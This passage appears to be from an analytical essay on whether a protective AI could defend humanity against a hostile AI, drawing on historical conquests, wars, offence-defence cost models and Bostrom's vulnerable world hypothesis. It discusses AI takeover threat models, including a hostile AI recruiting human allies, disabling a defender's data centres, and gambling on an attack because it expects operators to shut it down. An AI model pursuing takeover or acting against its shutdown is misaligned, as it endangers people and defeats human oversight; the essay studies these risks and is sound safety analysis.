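GCHQ also missed things that public researchers found. Ellis acknowledges that it had not anticipated a family of public methods based on a puzzle about filling a knapsack, although those methods turned out to be weak. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier, in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, argues that the British never thought of digital signatures, now one of the main uses of public-key methods, because a military organisation did not have the problems that signatures solve. A hostile AI could likewise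 possess a discovery and fail to see its uses. The DES case is also encouraging because the side that held the secret used it to protect people who had never heard of the attack.

### Techniques the other side could not recognise

Luck, neglect and secrecy can leave either side behind, but the most pessimistic argument is that a hostile AI would be ahead for a more durable reason, superior intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), make this argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Jakub Kraus's 2025 review of the book, reports that they compare humanity fighting a superintelligence to "a cavalry regiment from 1825" facing a modern army. The regiment would face weapons based on science it had never learned, and could not have listed them in advance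 or prepared for them. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to draw on fields that people do not yet understand.

In the model, *a* is close to zero for these technologies, and no amount of effort by the weaker side changes that. The smarter side wins nearly every race that matters, so the argument does not depend on a long series of lucky breaks. PauseAI's *Offense / Defense balance in AI safety*, a short statement by a campaign group, reaches a similar conclusion from the premise that nobody can predict what a far smarter AI would invent. But unpredictability alone does not show who will be first. If neither side can foresee the next technology, only the difference in intelligence gives one side an advantage.

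The journalist Timothy B. Lee, in Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, accepts that machines may surpass people but disputes how much follows from that. Lee argues that living things, wars and societies are too complicated to predict by thought alone, so researchers of any intelligence must run slow, error-prone experiments. Lee also objects to comparisons with chess. A person can hold their own against a chess program by running another copy and playing the moves it recommends, and people facing a hostile AI could likewise take advice from other AI systems. For Lee, the danger therefore depends on whether the best AI would be dramatically smarter than humans "advised by the second-best AI". Lee expects the first superhuman system to be only slightly better than the best people, and rival laboratories to match it within a few months.

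Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence would learn far more from existing data and simulations, design its inventions with wide margins for error, and use its first experiments to build faster laboratories. Kraus grants that this could speed research up a great deal but doubts that it would make something like microscopic self-replicating factories easy, especially for a system only moderately beyond human ability. Yudkowsky and Soares also reply that people would not know how to keep allied AI systems on their side. This does not apply if the protective AI is trustworthy, and their case then depends on the gap in ability between it and the hostile AI.

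Whether that gap would be large depends on how fast a small lead grows. MIRI's *The Problem* points out that an AI able to improve AI could start a feedback loop, with each improvement speeding up the next, and that AlphaGo Zero went from knowing nothing about Go to surpassing every human player in three days. If the leading system improved itself at a similar pace, a rival a few months behind could be as outmatched as someone from 1825 would be today. But Go has fixed rules and takes little compute to simulate, neither of which is true of research that waits on physical experiments. No measurement yet supports Lee's expectation of a few months' lead, either.

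If Lee is right and the protective AI keeps up so well that the two sides are equals, the cavalry comparison fails, but the defender is worse off than in the model's starting case, where it was ten times faster. With *a* and *b* both equal to 1 and *T* at half a year, there is a 30 per cent chance for each technology that the hostile AI discovers it first and is still the only one to have it after *T*. A protective AI that is only as good as its enemy therefore has to rely on very few decisive technologies being left to find, or on the enemy needing a long time to use one.

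## Whether a new weapon wins before the other side catches up

When a hostile AI discovers a technology first, a protective AI survives if it catches up before the hostile AI can use the technology to win. Premise 3 is that it will not catch up in time. In the model above, *T* was the time the hostile AI needs to get from discovery to victory, and the values of half a year and two years were arbitrary. The real figure depends on the weapon, the defender's reserves and what the attacker counts as winning.

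The most ambitious meaning of winning comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* set the standard for a decisive strategic advantage at "complete world domination". Whether a lead is that large depends on the opposition. EA Forum's short reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that would have won the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It adds that domination may be much harder than destruction, since a ruler may also have to be safe from every later challenger. A hostile AI could fall short of Bostrom's standard and still cause a catastrophe, for example by killing most of humanity and wrecking its own computers in the process. Many weapons in history have failed to bring domination, but that is weaker evidence about an attacker that only wants to destroy.

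### From an idea to a victory

To win with a new weapon, a side must design it, run experiments, produce it, deploy it and use it. Thought alone can shorten design almost without limit. It can also reduce the number of experiments, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect, but cells still take time to grow and metal under test still takes time to fail. Production needs materials and machines, and although a cleverer designer may need fewer of them, somebody or something still has to build the factory.

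In a chapter of the RAND collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, the political scientist James Fearon expects a lag between idea and use in almost every case. Suppose an AI has a brilliant idea for making swarms of drones work together. Turning it into factories and production processes involves a thousand small decisions, and an army then has to make thousands more before it can fight with the result. This takes time because the people who make these decisions disagree with each other and keep information to themselves.

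Some of that lag is specific to people. Copies of a single program might not have to bargain with one another, and a hostile AI with its own robots would not need to retrain an officer corps. But if it depends on human suppliers or accomplices, their delays will slow it too, and it faces the physical delays either way.

How much time an AI can save by thinking faster depends on the weapon. In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, pimpale notes that a nuclear weapon requires enriched uranium or plutonium and a biological weapon requires a laboratory, while a cyberweapon requires only a computer. Software is produced by copying it and deployed by sending it, so a faster thinker can speed up nearly every step from design to use, whereas with a bomb it can speed up only the early steps. A pathogen is in between, because the laboratory work is slow but the finished organism reproduces.

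Using a new weapon can also be difficult because some attacks can't be realistically rehearsed. Fearon's example is a disarming strike on a nuclear power, which would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stores at nearly the same moment. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right. If there were 1,000 independent steps and each had a 99.9 per cent chance of working, the whole plan would have only a 37 per cent chance. At 99.99 per cent per step, it would have a 90 per cent chance, and without a test the attacker could hardly tell which figure applied. A cautious attacker would hold back, but an AI that expected its operators to shut it down next week might consider a 37 per cent chance worth taking.

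### Four years with the only atomic bombs

The United States tested an atomic bomb in July 1945 and dropped two on Japan that August. The Soviet Union tested its first in August 1949. For those four years the United States had a weapon that no other country could build or stop, but it did not come to dominate the world. It could not even prevent Stalin from blockading the western half of Berlin in June 1948.

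Slow production was part of the reason. The Americans had only a few bombs in the first year, and each new one needed material that took enormous plants to make. The Soviet Union also had large reserves, and had beaten Germany even after losing much of its western territory and millions of soldiers.

The American nuclear monopoly is weaker evidence than it looks, because the United States never tried for total victory. According to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, there was serious discussion of exploiting the monopoly, and one option was to build up the arsenal and then threaten to use it. Nobody knows what would have happened if the Americans had bombed Soviet cities as fast as they could make the bombs. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, doubts that even a reliable nuclear monopoly would let a state win everyday disputes, because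 nuclear powers have often struggled against opponents without nuclear weapons. But the nuclear powers did not use their bombs in those wars either. The four years of monopoly show that a long lead can fail to bring victory when its holder has few weapons and some restraint, but a hostile AI might have no restraint.

### Small forces that took empires

*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) describes three cases that point the other way. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannon, and in 1521 he took the capital of an empire of several million people. Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers and captured the emperor at their first meeting. Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, and by 1513 he had carried out a plan first drawn up in 1506 to seize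 the strategic ports of the Indian Ocean. Kokotajlo, who says he has no expertise as a historian, concludes that a small force can occasionally conquer a large part of the world with technology and cunning only somewhat better than its opponents'.

In Mexico and Peru, the Spanish technological lead easily outlasted the decisive battles, because neither the Aztecs nor the Incas could have learned to make steel armour and gunpowder within two years. But the lead doesn't explain the victories by itself, and Kokotajlo agrees. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have taken Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them and gone home.

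The Spaniards' local allies did much of the fighting. At the final assault on Tenochtitlán, the Aztec capital, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors, many from peoples who resented Aztec rule. Pizarro arrived in the Inca Empire during a civil war. The Macmillan textbook *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires* lists divisions within the empires, along with Spanish boldness, firepower and horses, among the causes historians emphasise.

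Disease is the other large cause. Smallpox killed thousands in Tenochtitlán in 1521, and Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires* credits it as much as military resources and strategy for the city's fall. Kokotajlo replies that the disease struck Cortés's allies too, that it arrived after Cortés had held the emperor hostage and fled the city, and that he still had to fight his way back in against a huge army. Disease did not help Afonso, and some of his enemies had more cannon than he did. However, he was trying to take ports, a much smaller goal than conquering whole empires.

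A hostile AI could look for allies as Cortés did. Kokotajlo suggests imagining a war between two groups of people, one of which has AI advisers that end up in charge, rather than a war between people and robots. This would require no new physical weapon, and the defender's unity would matter more than its research.

A small force can also stop a large one from responding at all. When Pizarro captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa, the emperor's army of some 40,000 was stationed nearby but did not overwhelm the 168 Spaniards, probably in part because its soldiers feared for his life and had never seen such weapons. Pizarro gave orders through Atahualpa for months. A later Inca ruler, Manco Inca, wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements, and the Spanish did not gain full control until 1572, forty years after the ambush. Even this victory was slow by Bostrom's standard, though the Incas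 may have lost their best chance to prevent it when Atahualpa was captured on the first day.

### The Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973

Israel and Egypt fought two wars six years apart, which makes the comparison cleaner. On the morning of 5 June 1967, Israeli aircraft destroyed nearly the whole Egyptian air force on the ground in about three hours. The attack relied on superb intelligence about which airfields to hit and when the defences would be exposed, not on technology that Egypt couldn't match. Egypt had little left to respond with, and it admitted defeat on the fourth day. This account comes from Gawrych's *The 1973 Arab-Israeli War*, a US Army history.

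Egypt and Syria attacked Israel by surprise on 6 October 1973. Israeli intelligence gave only nine and a half hours' warning and got the time of the attack wrong by four hours. Egyptian infantry crossed the Suez Canal with portable anti-tank missiles and ambushed the Israeli tanks as they approached. Dense anti-aircraft fire, including mobile SAM-6 missiles that were new to the region, kept the Israeli air force from helping. By the end of the next morning, the Israeli armoured division in the Sinai had about 100 of its 291 tanks left. The air force lost thirty planes in the first 27 hours. A hasty counterattack on 8 October, mostly by tanks without infantry or artillery, failed badly.

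Israel still recovered, and on the night of 15 October its troops crossed the canal in the other direction. The response window in the Sinai never fully closed, because Israel had reserves and Egypt had limited aims. Two fresh armoured divisions began to reach the Sinai within a day, and Israeli commanders expected to have 640 tanks there by the third day of the war. President Anwar Sadat knew his army could not destroy Israel, and planned bridgeheads twelve to fifteen kilometres deep that would inflict losses and change the politics.

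Israel nearly ran out of time on the Golan Heights, which were much nearer to its towns. The Syrians reduced one Israeli brigade there from ninety tanks to fifteen and opened a road through the defences, but they hesitated, and Israeli reserves arrived. Shortly before the war, Israel's chief of staff had sent extra tanks to the Golan, bringing the force to 177. He sent them because war seemed possible, without knowing what the enemy would do. Gawrych also credits these tanks with saving the heights from certain capture.

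The recovery is one of seven cases in *On Flexibility*, a book on technological and doctrinal surprise by Meir Finkel, an Israeli colonel. *On Flexibility / Meir Finkel*, a review of the book by Asher (2015), describes how Israeli pilots first made their aircraft harder for missiles to find, then worked out new ways to attack the batteries, and by the end of the war, with industry's help, had cracked the SAM-6's electronic guidance. The lead had lasted less than three weeks. Finkel argues that armies should spend less effort on predicting surprises and more on the ability to recover from them, through loose doctrine, varied equipment and junior commanders who are allowed to improvise.

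Four of the seven cases in Finkel's *On Flexibility* are recoveries and three are failures, according to a review by Marcus (2014). Finkel chose them to illustrate a thesis, so the ratio doesn't measure how often armies recover. The failures include France in 1940, which fell within weeks to a German plan that relied more on deception than on any new machine. Two of the recoveries are German, one from the Soviet T-34 tank and the other from the foil strips that British bombers dropped to blind radar. Germany still lost the war, so countering each new weapon is not enough to win. Every army in the book had some resources left after the first attack with which to adapt.

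### Tabarrok's case for a stable balance

Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, argues that the long-run historical record looks as it would if defenders usually adapt. The cost of computing has fallen about ten-million-fold since the 1970s, yet hackers have not taken over the internet, and US military spending on cybersecurity grew by only about 4 per cent a year between 1980 and 2020. The cost of reading a human genome fell about a million-fold with no noticeable rise in biological attacks. Tabarrok's broadest evidence is that the share of the world's people who died in war each year swung widely between 1400 and 2013 but had almost no long-run trend, even though weapons changed from swords to jets and missiles.

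Tabarrok's tentative explanation is that every attacker is also a defender. An invader has to hold what it conquers, and a hacker needs good security, so each has reason to develop defences against its own weapons. A follow-up essay, *A theory of equilibrium in the offense defense balance*, adds that if $10,000 worth of drones can sink a $10 billion aircraft carrier, the navy will buy any protection that works and costs less than its carriers. Forecasts that hold the defence fixed while the offence improves therefore give only an upper limit on the damage.

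That is a sound correction to many alarming forecasts, but the data support it less than they seem to. Deaths in war don't measure how easy attack is. Cullen (2024), in *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"*, points out that strong defences can make wars longer and bloodier, as in the First World War. The number of deaths may mostly reflect how much a population will endure before it gives up. Cullen also argued that the worst wars had been growing deadlier, but moved away from this after a reader objected that such erratic data cannot establish a trend. The genome figures cover only a few years in which a small group could afford sequencing.

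Encryption is a counterexample from computer security, the first field that Tabarrok's essay considers. During the Second World War, elite teams fought over Germany's Enigma cipher, and the outcome was in real doubt. By the early 2020s anybody could download free software whose encryption, as far as outsiders knew, no government could break directly. The balance had moved a long way in the defender's favour. People then put banks and shops online because they could protect them. Had the balance moved the other way, they would have kept their valuables elsewhere, the internet would be smaller, and the share of it that criminals destroyed might look just as stable. The example shows that the balance can shift greatly while Tabarrok's measure stays flat, though it doesn't support the view that offence will win.

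His explanation also depends on what attackers want. Past conquerors wanted land, labour and tribute, and had to live in the world they had fought over. Cullen imagines an AI that makes the atmosphere unbreathable. If it no longer needed people to maintain its machines, it would have little reason to develop a defence, and people could not use the same weapon against it.

The historical record also has a survivorship bias. A 600-year series of war deaths can exist only if civilisation lasted for those 600 years, so it could never have included the end of civilisation, which is the event that matters most here. World averages also hide the peoples who did disappear. Cullen notes that many states have destroyed their neighbours during a temporary advantage, and that a later return to balance is no comfort to the victims.

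These objections are all compatible with Tabarrok's main observation that defenders adapt, but they leave open whether adaptation comes in time. In one of the follow-up essay's examples, long-range rifles made presidents easier to kill, and the Secret Service responded with armoured cars and bulletproof glass. But John F. Kennedy was still riding in an open car when a rifleman shot him in 1963. A country can survive the loss of a president and improve its protection afterwards. A reader of the essay replied that a balance of this kind survives when the shift is slow compared with how quickly the parties adapt, and breaks when the shift is large and fast.

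### RAND's wonder weapons

In 2025 two RAND researchers, Jim Mitre and Joel Predd, put the sudden emergence of decisive "wonder weapons" first among five hard problems that AGI would pose for national security. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, Mitre (2025) gave the example of a "splendid first cyber strike", an attack so good at finding holes in the enemy's computers that the enemy could not strike back with a cyberattack of its own. He also said that, in the history of military innovation, adopting a technology well has mattered more than inventing it first. This should be more reassuring about a rival army, since armies adopt technology slowly, than about a hostile AI that can put its own discoveries to use.

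Fearon, whose chapter responds to Mitre and Predd, thinks wonder weapons are too unlikely to justify an arms race or a pre-emptive attack. A state can disconnect its nuclear controls from outside networks, multiply decoys and move launchers at random. The effects of an attack that disables communications also wear off unless physical force follows. Weisiger considers cyberspace the most likely place for AI to outperform people by a wide margin, but also points out that systems can be disconnected. Weisiger adds that every innovation in the war in Ukraine has prompted a counter. As drones became more important, both sides invested in jamming and nets. An army that fights with advanced machines loses them quickly, so its supply of replacements limits how far it can press an advantage.

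These are good arguments about states, but much of Fearon's confidence rests on the fact that even a small nuclear power can destroy an invader's cities, and a hostile AI may have no cities. He offers no considered view on AI systems that act for themselves, and he admits he has no answer if an AI could brainwash or blackmail the people who control the weapons. He also grants that a side could gain a great deal in the short run if it could remove every intruder from its own networks while disabling the enemy's military communications, though he does not know whether this is realistic.

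In the ChinaTalk interview *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, calls the first mover's advantage in cyberspace "significant but perishable". AI speeds up both finding and fixing flaws, so whoever has the better system first can find or fix many of them before the rest catch up.

### When a short lead is enough

A weapon's speed matters relative to how quickly the defender can respond. Israel needed about a day to get its first reserves into the Sinai, and it had that long. Against a weapon that did its damage in six hours, it would have had only the 291 tanks already there. A protective AI would need time to recognise an attack, work out a counter, and get it built and distributed. It could do the thinking very fast, but building and distributing the counter would take it as long as anyone else. A software patch can go out in hours, but a vaccine takes longer.

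Stealth also shortens the time a defender has to respond, because a slow weapon that nobody notices until it is nearly finished leaves as little time as a fast one. Examples would be an infection that spread for months before anyone fell ill, or factories that an AI built underground or in space, as in Herd's scenario.

Late detection is much more dangerous when a weapon copies itself. If a factory makes a weapon at a steady rate and the attacker needs two years' output to win, a defender that notices when 1 per cent is ready still has almost the whole two years. A self-copying weapon that starts at a millionth of the amount needed must double about twenty times, and fewer than seven doublings remain when it reaches 1 per cent. A defender that notices then has about 46 days if the weapon doubles every week, but less than a week if it doubles every day. With daily doubling, a defender that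 notices only at 10 per cent has just over three days. Real growth slows as hosts, computers or materials run out, so these figures are too pessimistic for many weapons. Fearon worries more about engineered pathogens than about disarming strikes, and remarks that if everyone alive could make one, more than one person would try.

The power to disable the response can matter more than any of these, because it stops the defender from catching up. Israel's air strike did this to Egypt in 1967, and Pizarro did it to the Inca army by capturing the emperor. Egypt's missiles did not do it to Israel in 1973, because Israel's reserves, workshops and engineers were out of reach. A protective AI could be more exposed than any of these defenders. It runs in data centres that need electricity, cooling and network connections, and its operators have to be alive and willing to act on its advice. If the first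 attack removed those, the defender's rate of discovery, *a* in the model, would fall to zero, and even a week's lead would last until somebody restored them.

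## Whether every weapon has a defence

A protective AI might survive the first attack and learn exactly how the weapon works, yet still have no defence against it, just as doctors can understand a disease completely and have no cure. The model of the discovery race therefore made a generous assumption in treating the defender as safe as soon as it understood the weapon.

Weapons differ a great deal in how hard they are to stop once the other side understands them. Some are easy to counter. IBM's designers knew about differential cryptanalysis and made their cipher more resistant to it by choosing its tables carefully. Others are expensive or slow to counter. Israel spent nearly three weeks working out tactics and electronics against the SAM-6 while losing aircraft. There may also be weapons that no society has the resources to stop.

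A weapon that has no defence at first may have one later. Smallpox had no effective counter when it reached Tenochtitlán, and although a vaccine later eradicated it, the Aztecs needed one within months.

In the model, the hostile AI had to make the discovery first and then stay ahead for *T* years. If the weapon has no counter, the hostile AI only has to make the discovery eventually, even if the defender makes it first. At the model's rate of 0.1 a year, it has a 39 per cent chance of doing so within five years and a 63 per cent chance within ten. Making the defender a thousand times faster at making discoveries changes neither figure. A defender that already knew of the weapon could still try to keep the materials out of reach or shut the hostile AI down, but it would have to succeed before the attack.

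### The balance as a ratio of costs

Political scientists usually describe how good a defence is by comparing costs. In a 1978 article that began much of the modern debate, Robert Jervis described the relative ease of attack and defence in two ways, by how much each side gets for what it spends and by how much a side gains by moving first. In 1998, Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann argued for treating the advantage of moving first separately, and defined the offence-defence balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory divided by the cost of the defender's deployed forces. If an attacker must spend $3 million to overcome defences that cost $1 million, the balance is 3:1 and favours the defence. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) traces this history and extends the idea from territory to other aims, such as breaking into computers.

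A defender with more resources may hold out even when attack takes fewer resources than defence. If a hostile AI controls 1 per cent of the world's resources and the defenders control the rest, the defenders could in principle hold out even if they needed 99 units of resources to counter each unit used to attack. In practice, they also have to feed people, and they do not know which attack is coming. If they must prepare separately for ten kinds of attack and the hostile AI needs only one, they can hold out only if each defence takes no more than about ten times the resources of the attack. A weapon with no counter is the limiting case, in which no amount of resources is enough.

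### Two balances between the same opponents

A ratio such as 3:1 applies to one side attacking the other, and may be very different if they swap roles. For example, suppose one country lies on an open plain and its neighbour lies in the mountains. Taking half of the mountain country costs the plain country $3 for every $1 the mountain country spends on defence, a balance of 3:1. The plain is easier to invade, so the reverse attack costs the mountain country $1 for every $6 the plain country spends on defence, a balance of 1:6.

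Multiplying the two balances gives a *compound balance* of 3/1 × 1/6, or 1:2. A value below one means that both countries do relatively better by attacking. The plain country must spend three times as much as its neighbour to attack and six times as much to defend, while the mountain country can defend itself for a third of what its neighbour spends and attack for a sixth. If the plain country fortified its border until the second balance rose to 1:1, the compound balance would become 3:1 and both countries would have reason not to attack.

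A protective AI and a hostile AI also have two balances between them, one for the hostile AI's attack on people and one for the protective AI's hunt for the hostile AI, which was the contest LeCun had in mind. If the same numbers applied, hunting would take a lot of resources, but guarding everybody would take twice as many, so the protective AI would do better to hunt. The hostile AI would likewise do better to strike early than to hide. But the calculation leaves out the stakes. A failed hunt could leave people unguarded, while a hostile AI that lost one copy might have others.

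A defence against one attack can also make another more likely. Suppose a third country has a contagious weapon that it dares not use because the disease would spread back across the border. If the plain country seals itself behind walls to stop the mountain country's army, the walls would also keep the disease in, and the third country would lose its reason to hold back. Defenders therefore can't judge a protective technology only by the attack it was meant to stop.

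### When both sides spend more

Glaser and Kaufmann's ratio can change when both sides spend more, even if nobody invents anything. Garfinkel and Dafoe give the example of a border wall. An attacker can walk around a wall that covers half the border, so a wall that covers all of it is far more than twice as good. They suggest that France had this problem in 1940. Its fortified Maginot Line did not extend along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and the German plan exploited the gap. If both countries had been able to spend twice as much, France might have done better.

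Their model of software flaws shows the same effect in numbers. A program has ten flaws that nobody has found. An attacker and a defender each search for them, and one unit of effort finds one flaw on average. The defender repairs whatever it finds, so the attacker can use only the flaws that the defender missed. If the attacker spends *A* units and the defender spends *D*, with neither above ten, the expected number of usable flaws is

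*S* = *A* × (10 − *D*)/10.

| Effort by each side | Flaws the attacker finds | Share the defender missed | Flaws the attacker can use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 90% | 0.9 |
| 3 | 3 | 70% | 2.1 |
| 5 | 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 7 | 7 | 30% | 2.1 |
| 9 | 9 | 10% | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 0% | 0 |

When both sides search a little, they mostly find different flaws, and extra effort by both helps the attacker. If both keep searching, the defender eventually finds every flaw. The ratio of the attacker's effort to the defender's also falls and then rises. To expect one usable flaw, the attacker needs about 1.1 units of effort against a defender that puts in one, a ratio of 1.1:1. Against a defender that puts in five, the attacker needs only two, or 0.4:1. Against one that puts in nine, it needs all ten, and the ratio is back at 1.1:1. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling,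 and they also found it in a model of ground invasions.

AI increases the effort available to both sides, so this result gives some reason for hope in the long run and some reason for worry before then. Nobody knows how many dangerous technologies exist, so nobody can tell how far along the table the world is. The model also assumes that no new flaws appear during the search, but people keep writing software, which can add new flaws.

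Two sides that use similar tools tend to find the same flaws, which favours the defender. At five units each, complete overlap would cut the attacker's usable flaws from 2.5, the figure for independent searches, to zero. A protective AI built much like the hostile one might therefore be safer in this respect than a more original design, provided the two also search in the same places.

The pattern depends on two conditions that a new weapon might not meet. The defender must be able to cover every point of attack, and an attack on a fully covered point must fail. Software flaws meet the second condition because a repaired flaw is useless to an attacker. If finding a weapon did not let the defender stop it, the attacker could use everything it found, and more searching by both sides would only give the attacker more weapons.

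### Stopping a hundred warheads

A defence that works well against each weapon can still fail to stop them all, as in missile defence. Suppose an attacker fires 100 warheads and the defence has a 96 per cent chance of stopping each one, independently of the others. The chance that none gets through is 0.96¹⁰⁰, or about 1.7 per cent, and on average four get through. For an even chance of stopping all 100, the defence would need about a 99.3 per cent chance of stopping each warhead. For a 99 per cent chance of stopping them all, it would need about 99.99 per cent.

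If each interceptor hits 80 per cent of the time, a defender that fires two at each warhead will stop 96 per cent of warheads on average. Against 100 warheads, the chance of stopping all of them is about 45 per cent with three interceptors per warhead, 85 per cent with four and 97 per cent with five. The defender therefore needs 500 interceptors to be fairly sure of stopping every warhead. If an interceptor costs as much as a warhead, the defender must spend five times as much on interceptors as the attacker spends on warheads.

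The defender does worse as both sides grow. With 200 warheads and still two interceptors for each, eight get through on average and the chance of a perfect defence falls to about 0.03 per cent. Garfinkel and Dafoe reach the same conclusion for missiles fired at a warship. They doubt that the ship could ever launch enough interceptors to block every path, since the interceptors would get in each other's way. Defensive drones might come closer, because they can hover, coordinate and take on several attackers in turn.

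All these figures assume that each interceptor hits or misses independently of the others. A new decoy that fooled one interceptor would probably fool the rest, so firing five would be little better than firing one. A defender should expect this if the hostile AI has a technology the defender has never seen.

Whether a 96 per cent interception rate counts as failure depends on what the defender is trying to protect. A large country could survive the loss of four cities, terrible as that would be, and humanity certainly could, but a ship may not survive one hit. If each warhead carried an organism that spread by itself, a single warhead getting through could make 96 or even 99 interceptions useless.

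### Bostrom's urn of inventions

Missile defence is expensive but possible. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom considers technologies for which no affordable defence may exist. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

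Bostrom's main illustration is "easy nukes". He asks what would have happened if glass, metal and a battery had been enough to make a nuclear bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and a bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. These are so hard to make that only nine states have nuclear weapons today.

Szilard could hardly have kept the secret. Explaining to colleagues why they should avoid the subject would have spread the idea, and others would have reached it anyway. If a government had closed every physics department, some of the dismissed students would have guessed why, and there would have been too much glass and too many batteries to confiscate. Bostrom expects that extortionists, people with grudges and the curious would have destroyed many cities. In the optimistic version, survivors abandon the cities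 and live under very harsh policing.

A protective AI could know every detail of the bomb and still be unable to stop one that somebody had already assembled nearby. If one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, which Bostrom thinks is probably an underestimate, there would be about 8,000 such people. If a small bomb instead took five semi-skilled people a year to build, most cities would probably survive. But if the same five people could make a disease that killed billions from a single release, Bostrom expects that civilisation would probably fall within a few years.

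The hypothesis is more general than this example, and holds that if technological development continues, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves Bostrom's "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from committing crimes, countries cannot reliably solve problems together, and people's motives vary widely. Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. His remedy is much stronger policing and global governance.

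He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The thought experiment can't settle the matter, because easy nukes do not exist, but it shows that the difficulty of making a bomb was a fact about physics that nobody chose and nobody knew in 1933. There is also a reason to expect some luck of this kind, since accidents would probably have revealed long ago if common materials could easily release enormous energy. But natural accidents have tested only arrangements of matter that can arise naturally, and a capable AI could explore others.

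Even if the hypothesis is true, a protective AI would not necessarily lose by every standard. If 15 per cent of humanity died, 85 per cent would still be alive, which counts as survival in the sense used above. Bostrom also says that a vulnerability ends when protective technology makes the damage affordable to prevent, and that it is permanent only if no such technology is possible and people do not lose the dangerous knowledge.

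### Machines that copy themselves

Whether a defender has the resources to stop self-copying machines can depend on how early it notices them. Such machines would come from advanced nanotechnology, which would build objects with atomic precision and in large quantities. In the Foresight Institute paper *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann put this stage decades away and worry more about deliberate abuse than accidents.

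The twenty doublings in the earlier example turn one machine into about a million. The attacker builds only the first, but the defender has to deal with all of them. If destroying each machine costs as much as building the first, the ratio of the attacker's spending to the defender's starts at 1:1 and falls to about 1:1,000 after ten doublings and about 1:1,000,000 after twenty. An incomplete clean-up is only temporary. If the defender destroys 99.9 per cent of a million machines, about a thousand remain, and ten more doublings bring the number back to about a million.

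Stopping the machines is much easier if a defence is already in place. If it can destroy more than half of them in each doubling period, the population shrinks. At 60 per cent, 100 machines double to 200 and the defence then destroys 120, leaving 80. This is far less demanding than the 99.99 per cent that the missile defence needed, because the defence gets another chance in every period. However, it must be able to work at the scale of the attack, since destroying 60 per cent is easy when there are 200 machines but may be impossible when there are two million.

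K. Eric Drexler proposed a defence of this kind in 1986 and called it an *active shield*. Peterson and colleagues describe it as a network of devices, spread through the environment in advance, that would detect hostile machines and act against them at once. The devices would also watch one another and disable any that malfunctioned. Peterson and colleagues consider such a shield much more achievable than preventing anyone from ever launching an attack.

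Building the shield only after an attack has begun would probably fail, even if the shield could copy itself. A shield that grows as fast as the attackers but starts ten doublings later stays outnumbered by about a thousand to one while both keep growing.

Defenders may have time to prepare, because engineers could simulate advanced machines well before anyone could build them, and so could design the shield early. Peterson and colleagues doubt that the world would use this opportunity well. Whoever could build the machines first might attack before the others had a shield, and fear of that would give even peaceful rivals a reason to strike first. Peterson and colleagues suggest that everyone design the shield openly and deploy it at the same time, but they "see no simple answer" to the temptation to strike.

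The shield would also have to be secure against takeover, since a hostile AI that took control of it would have a weapon already in place everywhere. Peterson and colleagues point out that most of the techniques for building much more secure computer systems date from the 1960s and 1970s. Few people use them because that would mean replacing an enormous amount of existing software, so a defence can exist for half a century while protecting few people.

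### The warning about mirror bacteria

Nobody yet knows whether nanotechnology of this kind is possible. A better-studied candidate for a weapon without an adequate defence is *mirror life*, organisms whose molecules are mirror images of those in all known life. Many biological molecules are left- or right-handed, like gloves, and living things recognise each other's molecules partly by their shape. Evolution cannot produce a mirror organism step by step, so mirror life is one of the arrangements that have never arisen by accident in nature.

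In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria might provoke little immune response in people, animals and plants, and that many of the natural enemies that keep ordinary bacteria in check might be unable to attack them (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, *Confronting risks of mirror life*). The scientists could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. Most of them had been sceptical at first, and some had hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves.

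The group also considered defences such as specially made drugs and resistant crops. These might protect some people and places, but the group judged all such measures very unlikely to stop or reverse a spread through the world's ecosystems. The problem is scale, as it is with self-copying machines that the defender notices late. People know how some of the countermeasures might work but have no way to apply them across all the world's soils and seas, and the bacteria would be evolving in the meantime. John Glass, a co-author, told Scientific American that none of the group had thought of a countermeasure effective enough to save the biosphere (*Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*).

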